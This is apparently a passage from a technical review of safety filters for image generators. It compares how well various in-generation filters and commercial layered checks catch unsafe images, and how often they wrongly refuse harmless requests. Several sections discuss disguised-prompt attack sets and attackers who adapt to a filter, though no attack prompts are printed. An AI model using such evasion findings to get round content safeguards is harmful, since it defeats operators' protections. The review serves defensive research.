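Li and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted exposed body parts with a detector. The first three columns show how much each method reduced that count. MACE, like ESD, retrains the image model. The last two columns use 1,000 MSCOCO captions, on which the unprotected model scores 0.70 for text match.

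| | I2P (sexual) | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Text match | FID from the original model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strong | 81% | 43% | 48% | 0.64 | 41.1 |
| ESD | 94% | 88% | 98% | 0.63 | 50.6 |
| MACE | 95% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.59 | 51.0 |
| Detect-and-Guide | 92% | 88% | 78% | 0.72 | 23.7 |

Detect-and-Guide handles disguised prompts much better than SLD, though it does 14 points worse on MMA-Diffusion than on I2P. Li and colleagues describe its robustness as similar to that of retrained models, but five of the six retrained models they tested did better on MMA-Diffusion, with reductions of about 90% or more. None of the disguised prompts targeted Detect-and-Guide, so an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often.

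Detect-and-Guide's advantage is that harmless pictures still match their captions. However, its FID of 23.7, against 0.3 for NDM's redirecting version in a similar test, suggests that it alters many of them. Li and colleagues don't report how many.

They also don't report running times. The formula needs a third noise prediction at each corrected step, so a run could need up to about 50% more denoiser evaluations.

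### Disciplined Diffusion: blurring the finished picture

In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use an embedding filter to decide which requests need correction. The system then works in three stages:

1. A small network reshapes the prompt's embedding to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The filter finds the 11 nearest stored examples of each kind, and a second network turns the two sets of similarities into a safety score.
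2. If the filter flags the prompt, the model generates the complete picture without showing it to the user. The system encodes the picture as a latent, divides it into patches, and adds noise to one patch at a time. After each change, it decodes the latent and measures how far the picture's similarity to the harmful examples has fallen.
3. An automatic threshold divides the patches into two groups, and the system blurs the group with the larger falls.

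Suppose the garden party image on the dog-free service has a similarity of 0.30 to the stored examples of dogs, and adding noise to the patch with the dog's head lowers it to 0.22, a fall of 0.08. If adding noise to a patch of lawn leaves the similarity at 0.30, the fall is zero, so the lawn stays sharp.

This procedure corrects images by editing them rather than by steering denoising. That makes it closer to *SafeEditor* (2025), in which a multimodal model explains what is wrong with a finished picture and then edits it. The flag depends only on the prompt, so, like other embedding filters, it can't separate safe pictures from unsafe ones when the difference depends on the seed.

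Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that their method redirects the diffusion process. They describe corrected pictures with new compositions and fully clothed figures, which blurring can't produce. Either the examples came from a different version of the system or the description of the procedure is wrong.

### How reliable are the reported gains?

Zhang and colleagues report that the number of exposed body parts fell by 99.5% and 98.4% on the two SneakyPrompt sets and by 96.7% on I2P's sexual prompts. Another table in *Disciplined Diffusion* gives 92.8% instead of 99.5% for the same set. At the default threshold, however, Stable Diffusion's safety checker still classed 14% of the corrected images as harmful on I2P and 18% to 20% on SneakyPrompt.

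A bigger problem is that the comparison with refusal doesn't show that correction is safer. According to Zhang and colleagues, refusing every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the exposed body parts, against 92.8% for the full system. But in their threshold test, the filter flagged 99% of the same kind of prompts, and refusing those would have removed nearly all the exposed body parts.

On harmless captions, the CLIP score for text match fell only from 24.56 to 24.45. But blurring has little effect on this score, which was still 23.60 when the system corrected every picture. If wrongly flagged pictures lose about as much, the drop of 0.11 implies that the filter wrongly flagged roughly one caption in nine. The paper's text gives 24.4 instead of 23.60, which would imply about two in three. The paper does not report how many harmless prompts the filter flagged, which would have settled this.

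The added time is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking a prompt takes milliseconds, which is plausible. They also call the overhead of correction negligible, but give no timings. After generating the complete picture, the system has to decode the latent once per patch, or 64 times for an 8-by-8 grid.

### Modular energy steering: asking an outside judge

Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, let an existing model judge the emerging picture. At each step, the system estimates the finished latent, decodes it and passes the result to either CLIP or InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model. With InternVL2, it asks whether the picture contains the forbidden content and calculates

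ℓ = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.3, ℓ is 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance of "Yes" when only these two answers are counted. If this chance is above 50%, the system calculates how a small change to each number in the latent would affect ℓ, then moves the latent in the direction that lowers ℓ. The higher the chance of "Yes", the stronger the push. The operator can forbid something new by changing the question, without any training.

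The judge never receives the prompt, as with FlowGuard, but Tan and colleagues did test disguised prompts. The table shows the share that produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to a separate detector:

| | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% |
| CLIP as judge | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| InternVL2 as judge | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

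This is good evidence that estimates of the picture remain useful when somebody disguises the prompt. The exact figures are less certain, since an appendix reports 6.3% on MMA-Diffusion and 7.7% on UnlearnDiffAtk for the same CLIP model, and the Ring-A-Bell set has only 79 prompts. The test also wasn't adaptive.

For harmless captions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID, which measures distance from real photographs, rose only from 20.5 to 20.7 with CLIP and to 21.1 with InternVL2. But on Stable Diffusion 3 with CLIP, it nearly doubled, from 29.0 to 56.3, although Tan and colleagues call this a slight degradation. They also note that steering sometimes adds fine texture to the images.

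Generating an image took 4.0 seconds without protection, 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with InternVL2. The judge examines every step, so harmless requests take longer too. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) proposes to limit this delay by using extra computation only when unsafe content starts to appear.

### The cost of a mistake

A refusing filter lets unsafe pictures through only when it fails to detect them. A correcting system can also detect the content and fail to remove it. If it detects a share r of unsafe pictures and successfully corrects a share k of those, the share that remains unsafe is

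1 − r · k

If r is 95%, a refusing filter lets 5% through, while a system that successfully corrects 90% of what it detects lets 14.5% through. Refusal is therefore the safer use of the same detector for content an operator can't tolerate at all. Alternatively, the operator could run an image filter on the corrected picture and refuse the request if anything unsafe remains.

Correction makes false alarms less disruptive because users whose requests the system wrongly flags still receive a picture. Detect-and-Guide might change one region slightly, while Disciplined Diffusion would probably blur part of the image, because its threshold divides the patches into two groups even when none is harmful.

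But users can at least tell when a request has been refused. If a user of the dog-free service asks for "A wolf in the snow" and gets a fox, they may conclude that the model is bad at wolves. They have no reason to complain, so the operator may never learn of the false alarm. The error might not matter on a greeting card, but it would in a field guide.

### Whether the user is told

Neither Li and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues describe telling the user that an image was corrected. Zhang and colleagues avoid an explicit "allowed" or "blocked" signal, because people who disguise prompts can use refusals to find the filter's limits.

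It isn't clear how much correcting an image instead of refusing it helps against attackers. A blurred patch still shows that the system intervened, and where. Zhang and colleagues used existing sets of disguised prompts, so they didn't test whether attackers make slower progress when they see corrected images than when they see refusals. Honest users also get no explanation to help them understand an altered image.

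*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a browser extension that makes the opposite choice. It rewrites posts and alters images on Reddit according to each viewer's own filters, and marks whatever it has changed. In a check of 75 images marked as changed, 9 were unaltered or altered in the wrong place. Of the other 66, 4 didn't match what the viewer had asked to filter. An image service that labels its corrections would therefore have to check that the labels are right.

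## What deployed image services disclose about their filters

Researchers tested the in-generation filters on image models that anyone can download, but many people use commercial services, whose filters outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI says users create 4 billion images a week with its products, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). At that scale, wrongly refusing one request in a thousand would block about 4 million images a week.

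Much of the public information about these filters comes from the system cards and model cards that developers publish alongside new models. OpenAI's cards describe the order of its checks and report how many unsafe images get through. Google's cards for its image models are much less specific.

### The order of OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks before and after generation:

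1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules. This happens before the request reaches the image system.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks all the text and pictures going into the image generator and can block the generation. The monitor accepts both text and images.
3. If the request passes, the generator makes the picture.
4. The monitor examines the finished picture and blocks it if it violates the policy.

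OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures together with the user's instructions, because an edit can break the rules even when neither the picture nor the instruction does so alone. For example, if a service banned images of dogs, a photograph of an empty kennel and the instruction "add the usual occupant" would each be acceptable, but combining them would produce a picture of a dog.

The first check changed during 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes text classifiers at this stage, while the September card describes a language model. OpenAI doesn't report how much the change helped. It has since released Images 2.6, which has its own card in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index, so the current setup may differ from the one described here.

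In ChatGPT, the chat model can also refuse a request itself. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, in which the model can search the web and plan the picture before generating it. OpenAI trained this mode to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures where possible. NDM's redirecting version aims to do much the same by a different method.

### One layer compared with two

The April card is especially useful because it reports what each layer would have caught alone. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and generated pictures from them. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether it broke the rules. For each violating picture, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt check, the image check or both would have stopped it.

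| Images 2.0 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the prompt check alone would have let 156 violating pictures through, and the image check alone would have missed 87. Together they missed 27. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the expected number would be

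685 · (156 / 685) · (87 / 685) ≈ 20

The actual number is only slightly higher, so the checks mostly miss different images. That is why adding the weaker check still helps. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, close to the 58 that got through.

Thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures than standard mode, but the checks caught a smaller share of them. So both checks missed violations at nearly the same rate overall, in 0.9% of all pictures generated in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Perhaps in thinking mode the model had already turned the most obvious requests into safe pictures, leaving the cases that are hardest to detect.

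The prompt check's catch rate fell by 29 points between the two modes, while the image check's fell by 10. Thinking mode can add material from web searches or its own planning, which a check of the user's prompt might not cover. That would explain the difference, but OpenAI doesn't test whether it does.

The image check outperformed the prompt check, which is consistent with images containing evidence that the prompts lack. But the grader and the image check are both automated and may miss the same kinds of violation, which would make the image check look better than it is. The card also doesn't report results for disguised and openly unsafe prompts separately, so it doesn't show which check is more robust to rewording.

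### Results by type of content

For Images 2.5, OpenAI again used prompts designed to produce violations, but reported results for the whole system instead of for each layer. The table covers Sunburst, the more detailed of the model's two versions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Violation shown | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
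| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The overall rate of violations shown is low in large part because the image model produced a safe picture for more than three-quarters of the prompts. The filters missed more than a fifth of the few violations involving wrongdoing, but caught almost all of those involving sexual content, where they had to stop nearly nine-tenths of the requests. A filter's results on nudity, the subject of most research on in-generation filters, may therefore be a poor predictor of its results on other content.

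These catch rates assume that every blocked request would have produced a violating picture. If some would have produced safe ones, the true catch rates are lower. Some categories also contain few prompts. The percentages for extremism, where Sunburst showed no violations, are consistent with a set of just 39.

It isn't clear that Images 2.5 is safer than Images 2.0. On the same test, Images 2.0 showed violations for 1.64% of prompts, compared with 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, the faster version of 2.5. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in this rate, overall or in any category. The 1.64% is nearly twice the rate for standard mode in the April card, so figures from different cards aren't directly comparable.

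Even at a rate of 1.09%, 64 prompts would give a user about a 50% chance of getting at least one violating picture, assuming each new prompt has that chance of success independently of the others. A provider can reduce this risk by monitoring accounts as well as individual requests. For biological misuse, OpenAI reviews conversations afterward and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern.

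OpenAI also uses the monitor to look for biological content, such as diagrams that could help someone make a toxin. For Images 2.0, OpenAI tested it on 772 images of this kind. The card says that the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of similar text-based systems, but gives neither figure.

### Harmless requests refused

Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card reports how often the filters refuse harmless requests. This is a serious omission because a filter could catch every violation by refusing every request.

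OpenAI did publish a figure for an earlier system. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that the company introduced in ChatGPT that March. Outside testers tried to get past its safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The results that OpenAI (2025) reports show the effect of adding refusals by the chat model:

| | Prompt and output blocking | With chat-model refusals added |
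|---|---|---|
| No violating output | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Allowed requests not refused | 94.1% | 85.6% |

The extra layer reduced violating outputs from 4.5% to 2.9%, preventing about a third of the violations that the other checks missed. But it raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%, refusing about 9% of the harmless requests that the other checks would have passed.

Layers add up in this way because a request has to pass all of them. If two checks wrongly refuse shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse

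1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂)

With rates of 5.9% and 9%, this gives 14.4%. A second layer therefore blocks more harmless requests unless all its false alarms are on requests the first layer would have refused anyway.

These harmless requests came from conversations in which testers were trying to defeat the filters, so many were probably close to the limit of what OpenAI allows. The rate for everyday requests should be lower. Still, the result fits Cheng and colleagues' tests of DALL·E 3, in which ChatGPT refused harmless but risky-sounding requests far more often than the API did.

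OpenAI was trying to refuse less at the time. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, its head of model behaviour described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing real-world harm. But a more permissive policy can raise the rate of wrongful refusals as OpenAI measures it. OpenAI counts a refusal as wrongful only if its policy allows the request, so the rate goes up if it permits a new subject that its filters still block.

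### Google's model cards

Three Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), list the same safety measures. Some apply during training, such as data filtering and human feedback. The last item listed is "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering".

The cards don't specify whether this filtering examines the prompt, uploaded pictures, the finished image or some combination. They also omit the order of the checks and any figures for unsafe images blocked or harmless requests refused. The Flash-Lite card, from June 2026, does have detailed tables comparing the model's picture quality and editing with its rivals'. Google has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) with version 2.1 in the Gemini app, according to Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*.

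*A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (also known as Nano Banana Pro) a safe rate of 52% on the T2ISafety benchmark. Seedream 4.5, a rival model, scored 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

The two companies' models faced different prompts, and the benchmark's definition of "safe" may be stricter than either company's policy. The 52% score also combines the image model's own behaviour with that of any filters. For these reasons, it doesn't show that Google's filters are much worse than OpenAI's.

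### Who can read the model's internal signals

The OpenAI and Google cards describe no filter that reads signals from inside the generator. The monitor in OpenAI's cards checks the inputs and the finished image. Alibaba researchers have published *InGuard*, a design that does read internal signals, but its publication doesn't show what any commercial service runs.

A company that hosts an image model can read any of the model's internal values and stop a generation at any point, even if another company trained it. So a small business running a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion on its own servers could use IGD or Wukong.

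OpenAI described its 2025 image generator as autoregressive, which means that it produces a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise from the whole picture at once. IGD and NDM rely on predicted noise, which such a model doesn't produce. It does have other internal values, but researchers would need to test whether those reveal unsafe content early enough to be useful. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't describe how those models generate pictures.

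Customers who use a model through an API have much less choice. According to the developer documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, customers can generate and edit images, but they can't fine-tune the model or request embeddings from it. A children's publisher that wanted no dogs in its pictures could check each prompt before sending it and each image it received. It couldn't read the model's latents or stop a generation when a dog began to form.

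The main argument for embedding filters is that they read the same vectors as the image model. If the publisher built one with a separate text encoder, such as CLIP, it would read different vectors and would effectively be a prompt filter.

A provider could remove some of these limits without releasing the model. For instance, it could run an in-generation filter itself and let customers choose the forbidden subjects and the threshold. Customers would have to trust the filter or test it by checking the pictures it let through. They couldn't check its refusals this way, because those pictures would never be finished.

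Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights has full access to its internal signals and also decides whether any filter runs. A filter that works during generation would be as easy to leave out as Stable Diffusion's safety checker if it were a separate classifier. A licence can require users to keep the filter, but the developer cannot directly see whether they do so on a private computer.

Developers of downloadable models can instead build protection into the weights, by removing unsafe pictures from the training data or by retraining the model with a method such as ESD or MACE. This protection is harder to remove than a separate filter, but Friedrich and colleagues found that further training can weaken it, even if the new pictures are all safe.

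## What the designs share, where they differ and what limits them

Seven of the filters in the table work while the image is forming, and AEIOU, an embedding filter, is included for contrast. The generators listed are the ones used in each filter's own study.

| Filter | Signal it reads | When it acts | Source of labels | Generators tested | Disguised prompts tested? | Adaptive test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
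| AEIOU | Attention heads in the text encoder | Before denoising | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (adaptive tests) | Yes | Yes |
| NDM | Predicted noise | Step 1 of 50 | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 | Yes | No |
| Wukong | Features inside the denoiser | Step 10 of 50 | Images | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL | Yes | No |
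| CSTI | The prompt's effect on the denoiser's activations | Step 15 of 50 | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, XL, 3.5 Medium; Z-Image | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| InGuard's latent detector | Estimate of the finished latent | About halfway | Images | Z-Image-Turbo, Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage, FLUX.2, InternVL-U | Not in its main benchmark | Not in its main benchmark |
| FlowGuard | Rough picture made from the latent | Step 20 of 50 | Images | Nine, including FLUX, PixArt and Qwen-Image | No | No |
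| Detect-and-Guide | Attention map for a fixed concept | From step 5 on | Marked regions in eight pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | No |

All eight designs leave the image model unchanged and add a small trained component. Their scores can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different prompts, labels and thresholds.

Li and colleagues ran IGD and Wukong on the same prompts in the CSTI study, and neither was consistently better. IGD had the higher average catch rate on four generators, and Wukong did on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On Z-Image, Wukong caught 96% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts and IGD caught 37%, but on another collection of nudity prompts IGD caught 71% and Wukong 48%. Detect-and-Guide, used as a detector, caught about 75% of nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 33% of violent ones.

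### When the signal appears

The studies seem to disagree about when unsafe content becomes detectable.

| | What the classifier receives | Labels | Change during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | Predicted noise | Prompts | Clearest separation in the first few steps, then fading |
| IGD | Predicted noise | Prompts | Accuracy of 91% at step 5, 81% at step 15, 90% at step 50 |
| Wukong | Denoiser's features | Images | AUROC above 0.7 at step 1, peak within ten steps |
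| FlowGuard | Latent, as a rough picture | Images | F1 of 0.75 at the earliest steps tested, 0.95 at the end |

The most likely explanation is that the classifiers pick up two kinds of information, which become available at different times. The denoiser receives the prompt's embedding at every step, so its output depends on the prompt from the start. The latent begins as pure noise, and the picture forms in it gradually. A classifier that reads the denoiser's output can therefore succeed early by detecting the prompt, while one that reads only the latent cannot succeed until enough of the picture has formed.

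*SafeRedir* (2026), a method that alters the embeddings of unsafe prompts, provides a fairly direct test by comparing detectors that receive only the text, only the latent, both, or both plus the step number. At early steps, the latent-only detectors were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and they improved only at later steps. This comparison is cleaner than one between separate studies because it changes the detector's input within a single experiment.

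At the earliest steps, FlowGuard has an F1 of 0.75. This is only slightly better than the F1 of about 0.70 that a filter would get by refusing everything, because about 54% of the pictures in FlowGuard's test set are unsafe.

Wukong uses features that the denoiser computes from both the prompt and the latent, so it should work from the start and then improve. Liu and colleagues report only that its AUROC at step 1 was above 0.7 on all three main datasets, where the best text filter reached 0.78 to 0.84. If Wukong started close to 0.7, it had no advantage over the text filter at that point and gained its advantage between then and step 10, when it scored 0.88 to 0.95. It probably peaks earlier than FlowGuard because the denoiser has learned to recognise content through heavy noise, whereas FlowGuard only blurs the noise away.

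IGD's recovery after step 15 needs a further explanation, since it reads predicted noise throughout. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, each prediction is related to the one before it by

ε_new = ε_old + √(ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)) · (x̂_old − x̂_new)

where x̂ is the estimate of the finished latent and ᾱ is the value at the new step. So the predicted noise changes only when the estimated picture changes. With Stable Diffusion's noise levels, the factor in front is about 0.1 at step 5, 0.4 at step 20 and 3 at step 45. If the estimate at one position moves from 0.5 to 0.3, the predicted noise there rises by about 0.02 at step 5 but by about 0.6 at step 45. Late predictions can therefore carry clear traces of the picture. The estimate also changes less towards the end, however, so the formula makes the recovery plausible without proving its cause.

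Yang and colleagues also trained a version of IGD on the predicted noise from all the steps. Its false-positive rate at 95% recall was 5.93%, compared with 26.12% for step 5 alone. The sampler builds the finished latent from the starting noise and all the predictions, so this classifier had nearly all the information in the picture. But combining steps 5, 25 and 45 lowered the rate only to 22.57%. The gain should have been larger if step 5 carries information about the prompt and step 45 about the picture. It may have been small because the labels were based on the prompts, so recognising the picture would help the classifier little.

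The labels could also account for part of the pattern, which weakens the explanation as a whole. The two filters that do well at the start had labels based on prompts, while the two that improve as the picture forms had labels based on images.

Scoring a filter at every step on one prompt with many seeds would test this explanation. If the explanation is right, a filter like NDM would start with an AUROC near 0.5, even though it distinguishes different prompts well at step 1, and its AUROC would rise as the pictures diverged.

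### What the signals can't reveal about a request

Signals from inside the generator can at best indicate what the model will draw, although Yang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues write about intent. The signals contain no information about why the user asked for the image or whether it would be acceptable where the user plans to put it.

One category in *InGuard*'s benchmark covers five restricted cartoon characters, including SpongeBob SquarePants. It also includes harmless lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal without ears, to check that a filter doesn't confuse them with the real characters. A good detector could learn that distinction from the picture. But if the company that owns SpongeBob requests a poster for its own film, and somebody else requests the same poster to sell on T-shirts, the two requests could produce identical latents at every step even though only one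 of them might break the rules.

The same is true of medical, historical and educational pictures. In the FlowGuard study, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as unsafe is subjective and depends on context. Their experiment used two definitions. The policy they gave to the rival models allows educational or documentary material in several categories, but the instructions for labelling FlowGuard's training pictures contain no such exceptions. People labelled the test pictures, and it isn't clear which definition they followed, so some of the rivals' apparent mistakes may have been correct under the policy those models were given.

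A prompt filter has an advantage here, because users can state their purpose in the prompt. "A labelled diagram of a dog's skeleton for a veterinary textbook" gives a language model a reason to make an exception to a ban on dogs. The user could be lying, but FlowGuard's classifier doesn't receive the statement. An operator can also use context from outside the request, for instance by applying a different rule to a publisher's account. Liu and colleagues list this as an advantage of separate filters over retraining the image model, which removes the content for everyone.

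The filters also differ in what they are meant to catch. Li and colleagues designed CSTI to block risky prompts even when they would not have produced an unsafe image, partly because such prompts can spoil the image anyway. Under Wukong's labels, the same refusal would be a mistake. An operator therefore needs to know whether a refusal means that the prompt was risky or that the image would have been unsafe, especially before treating it as evidence against a user.

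### Opponents who know about the filter

Five of the seven in-generation filters in the table have been tested on disguised prompts, mostly from collections such as MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt. Those prompts were designed to get past text filters or image models altered to avoid unsafe content, not classifiers of predicted noise or denoiser features. A high catch rate therefore shows that a prompt that evades one kind of filter doesn't automatically evade another. It doesn't show how the filter would perform against someone trying to evade it.

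AEIOU refused nearly all the ready-made disguised prompts, but the informed attacker in the test by Wang and colleagues still succeeded with 28 of 100 prompts.

In-generation filters may handle disguised prompts better, because an unsafe picture always leaves its content in the finished latent. But this protection is complete only at the end of the run, and only if the classifier recognises the content. If early predictions mostly reflect the prompt, a filter that acts at step 1 or 5 depends on the model representing a disguised prompt much like an open one. Embedding filters rely on a similar assumption. Filtering later should be harder to evade but would save less time.

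There is little direct evidence. *AEGIS* (2026), which steers the denoiser's attention heads away from unsafe content, reports that an informed attacker could partly suppress the activity AEGIS targets but didn't recover the unsafe images. This result is encouraging, but AEGIS's own developers ran the test. It also may not apply to filters that refuse requests, because a steering method can succeed by changing the image even when its detector is unsure, which those filters can't do.

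An adaptive test of IGD, Wukong or CSTI would need to count the unsafe images that reach the user, preferably with people judging them. Counting only the prompts that pass the filter would exaggerate the filter's weakness, because a prompt altered heavily enough to pass may no longer produce an unsafe image. GuardT2I found this trade-off in its adaptive test.

### How much accuracy an early verdict gives up

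Image filters are the natural standard for accuracy, but most studies of in-generation filters compare them mainly with text filters or put image filters at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues tested no image filters against Wukong. Yang and colleagues gave image classifiers the same rough, noisy pictures as FlowGuard and found that FlowGuard led at every step they plotted, up to step 49. Even at step 49, the classifiers were not given finished, full-size pictures.

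Sun and colleagues compared NDM with Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. On I2P's sexual prompts, 60.7% of requests produced a sexual image without protection, 36.7% with the safety checker, and 6.2% when NDM refused every request it flagged. On MMA-Diffusion, the figures were 90.9%, 37.1% and 4.0%.

The figures for NDM are the shares of prompts it failed to flag, not the shares that produced sexual pictures. It flagged 93.8% of the I2P prompts and 96.0% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, leaving 6.2% and 4.0%. Counting every request that NDM passed as a failure, whatever picture it produced, is too strict. But the comparison is far too lenient in another way, because it doesn't penalize false alarms, so a filter that refused every request would score 0%. The safety checker is also an old and fairly weak image filter.

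*InGuard* comes closest to directly testing whether a filter can match an image filter before the image is finished. Its latent detector's average F1 was less than two percentage points below that of a similar classifier that examined finished images. Both classifiers were trained for the task, so neither had to process noise unlike its training data. This is good evidence that a filter can be nearly as accurate as an image filter if it reads an estimate of the finished latent about halfway through generation. It doesn't show how much accuracy a filter loses by acting at step 1, 5 or 10.

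*InGuard* also compares whole systems. The complete version, with its embedding filter, correction stage and latent detector, kept 97.9% to 98.8% of results safe on the five generators, matching or beating a conventional pair of prompt and image classifiers. It disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less, and the added parts had roughly a quarter as many parameters. Some of the improvement comes from correcting pictures instead of refusing requests, so the detector isn't responsible for all of it. The benchmark is a fairer test than a mixture of I2P and MSCOCO. A vision-language model wrote both the risky and the harmless prompts from real images, so a filter is much less able to succeed by recognising a style of writing. Some of the harmless prompts also describe scenes close to the limit of what the rules allow. The same group produced the benchmark and the system, so an independent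 replication would be valuable.

An operator can use both kinds, with an early filter to save time and an image filter to catch what gets through. The early filter then needs a low false-positive rate more than a high catch rate, because the image filter can still block unsafe images that the early filter misses but can't restore harmless ones that the early filter stopped during generation.

### Fewer steps and different architectures

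Most of the timing results assume 50 denoising steps, but many newer models use far fewer. *InGuard* avoids 50% to 55.6% of the steps on requests that it stops midway. The higher figure is equivalent to skipping five steps out of nine. A run that short has no equivalent of "step 5 of 50", because each step replaces several steps of a longer run.

Refusing a request early also saves less time when generation takes fewer steps. In Wukong's timings on Stable Diffusion XL, preparation took 0.40 seconds, each step 0.14, decoding 0.46 and the classifier 0.12. If the same model needed only 4 steps, a full run would take about 1.4 seconds, and a refusal during the first step would save about 0.8. The filter would reduce the total time across all requests only if it refused more than about 14% of them, compared with about 2% for 50 steps. With so few steps, checking the finished image instead would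 add little time and give the filter better evidence.

Distillation can also remove the signal. CSTI compares the denoiser's activations with and without the prompt, which adds almost no computation when the model already runs both passes for guidance. A model distilled to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single pass no longer runs the one without the prompt. The operator would have to add that pass back for the steps CSTI uses, and would first need to check that the comparison still gave a useful signal.

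Wukong would need changes to work on diffusion transformers such as FLUX, which often lack separate cross-attention layers, but the early signal seems to be present in them too. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces how unsafe content enters the image and finds that, when the model generates from a text prompt, most of it passes from the text to the image in the first few steps.

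When a user edits an uploaded picture, by contrast, the same study finds that unsafe content comes mainly from the picture through most of the run, while the written instruction plays a smaller part. A filter trained on text prompts may therefore rely on a signal that is weak in edits. None of the main results for IGD, NDM, Wukong or FlowGuard involve editing, although commercial services offer it widely.

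Detecting unsafe content in a transformer also seems easier than removing it. The method in *What Concepts Lie Within?* detects unsafe content almost perfectly at the first step. But when it suppressed the influence of risky words in FLUX, 45.9% of the sexual prompts still produced risky images, down from 100%, as did 52.3% of the horror prompts and 22.7% of the drug-use prompts.

Newer models also often produce harmless pictures from the old collections of disguised prompts. In the *InGuard* tests, 45% to 60% of the pictures from Ring-A-Bell's prompts were unsafe, but on Z-Image-Turbo only 11% of the pictures from MMA-Diffusion's prompts were. If the full version of Z-Image behaves similarly, most of the MMA-Diffusion prompts in the CSTI study gave harmless pictures on that model, and IGD was right not to flag many of the prompts it appeared to miss. Confirming this would require labels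 based on the generated pictures.

Autoregressive generators draw an image piece by piece. If one works from the top down, a dog at the bottom of the picture doesn't exist until near the end, whereas a diffusion model starts to lay out the whole scene at once. The autoregressive generator's internal values might still reveal the dog early, since it processes the prompt before drawing anything, but that would again be evidence about the prompt. Every generator in the table removes noise in steps, so these studies can't show which signals would work in an autoregressive model.

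### When unsafe requests are rare

Most of the tests used equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. On a service for the general public, unsafe requests may be much rarer. If a share π of requests is unsafe, and the filter catches a share r of those and refuses a share f of the safe ones, the share of its refusals that are correct is

r · π / (r · π + f · (1 − π))

Yang and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 16.78% for IGD at 95% recall. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, IGD would refuse 95 of them along with 1,661 of the 9,900 safe requests. Only about 5% of its 1,756 refusals would be correct.

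The 16.78% is the average of two tests with different thresholds, and an operator would have to pick one. The table repeats the calculation for each test, for the version of IGD that uses all steps, and for the rate at which half the refusals would be correct.

| | False-positive rate | Safe requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD, unaltered prompts | 26.12% | 2,586 | 3.5% |
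| IGD, average | 16.78% | 1,661 | 5.4% |
| IGD, disguised prompts | 7.44% | 737 | 11.4% |
| IGD, all steps, unaltered prompts | 5.93% | 587 | 13.9% |
| Needed for half to be correct | 0.96% | 95 | 50% |

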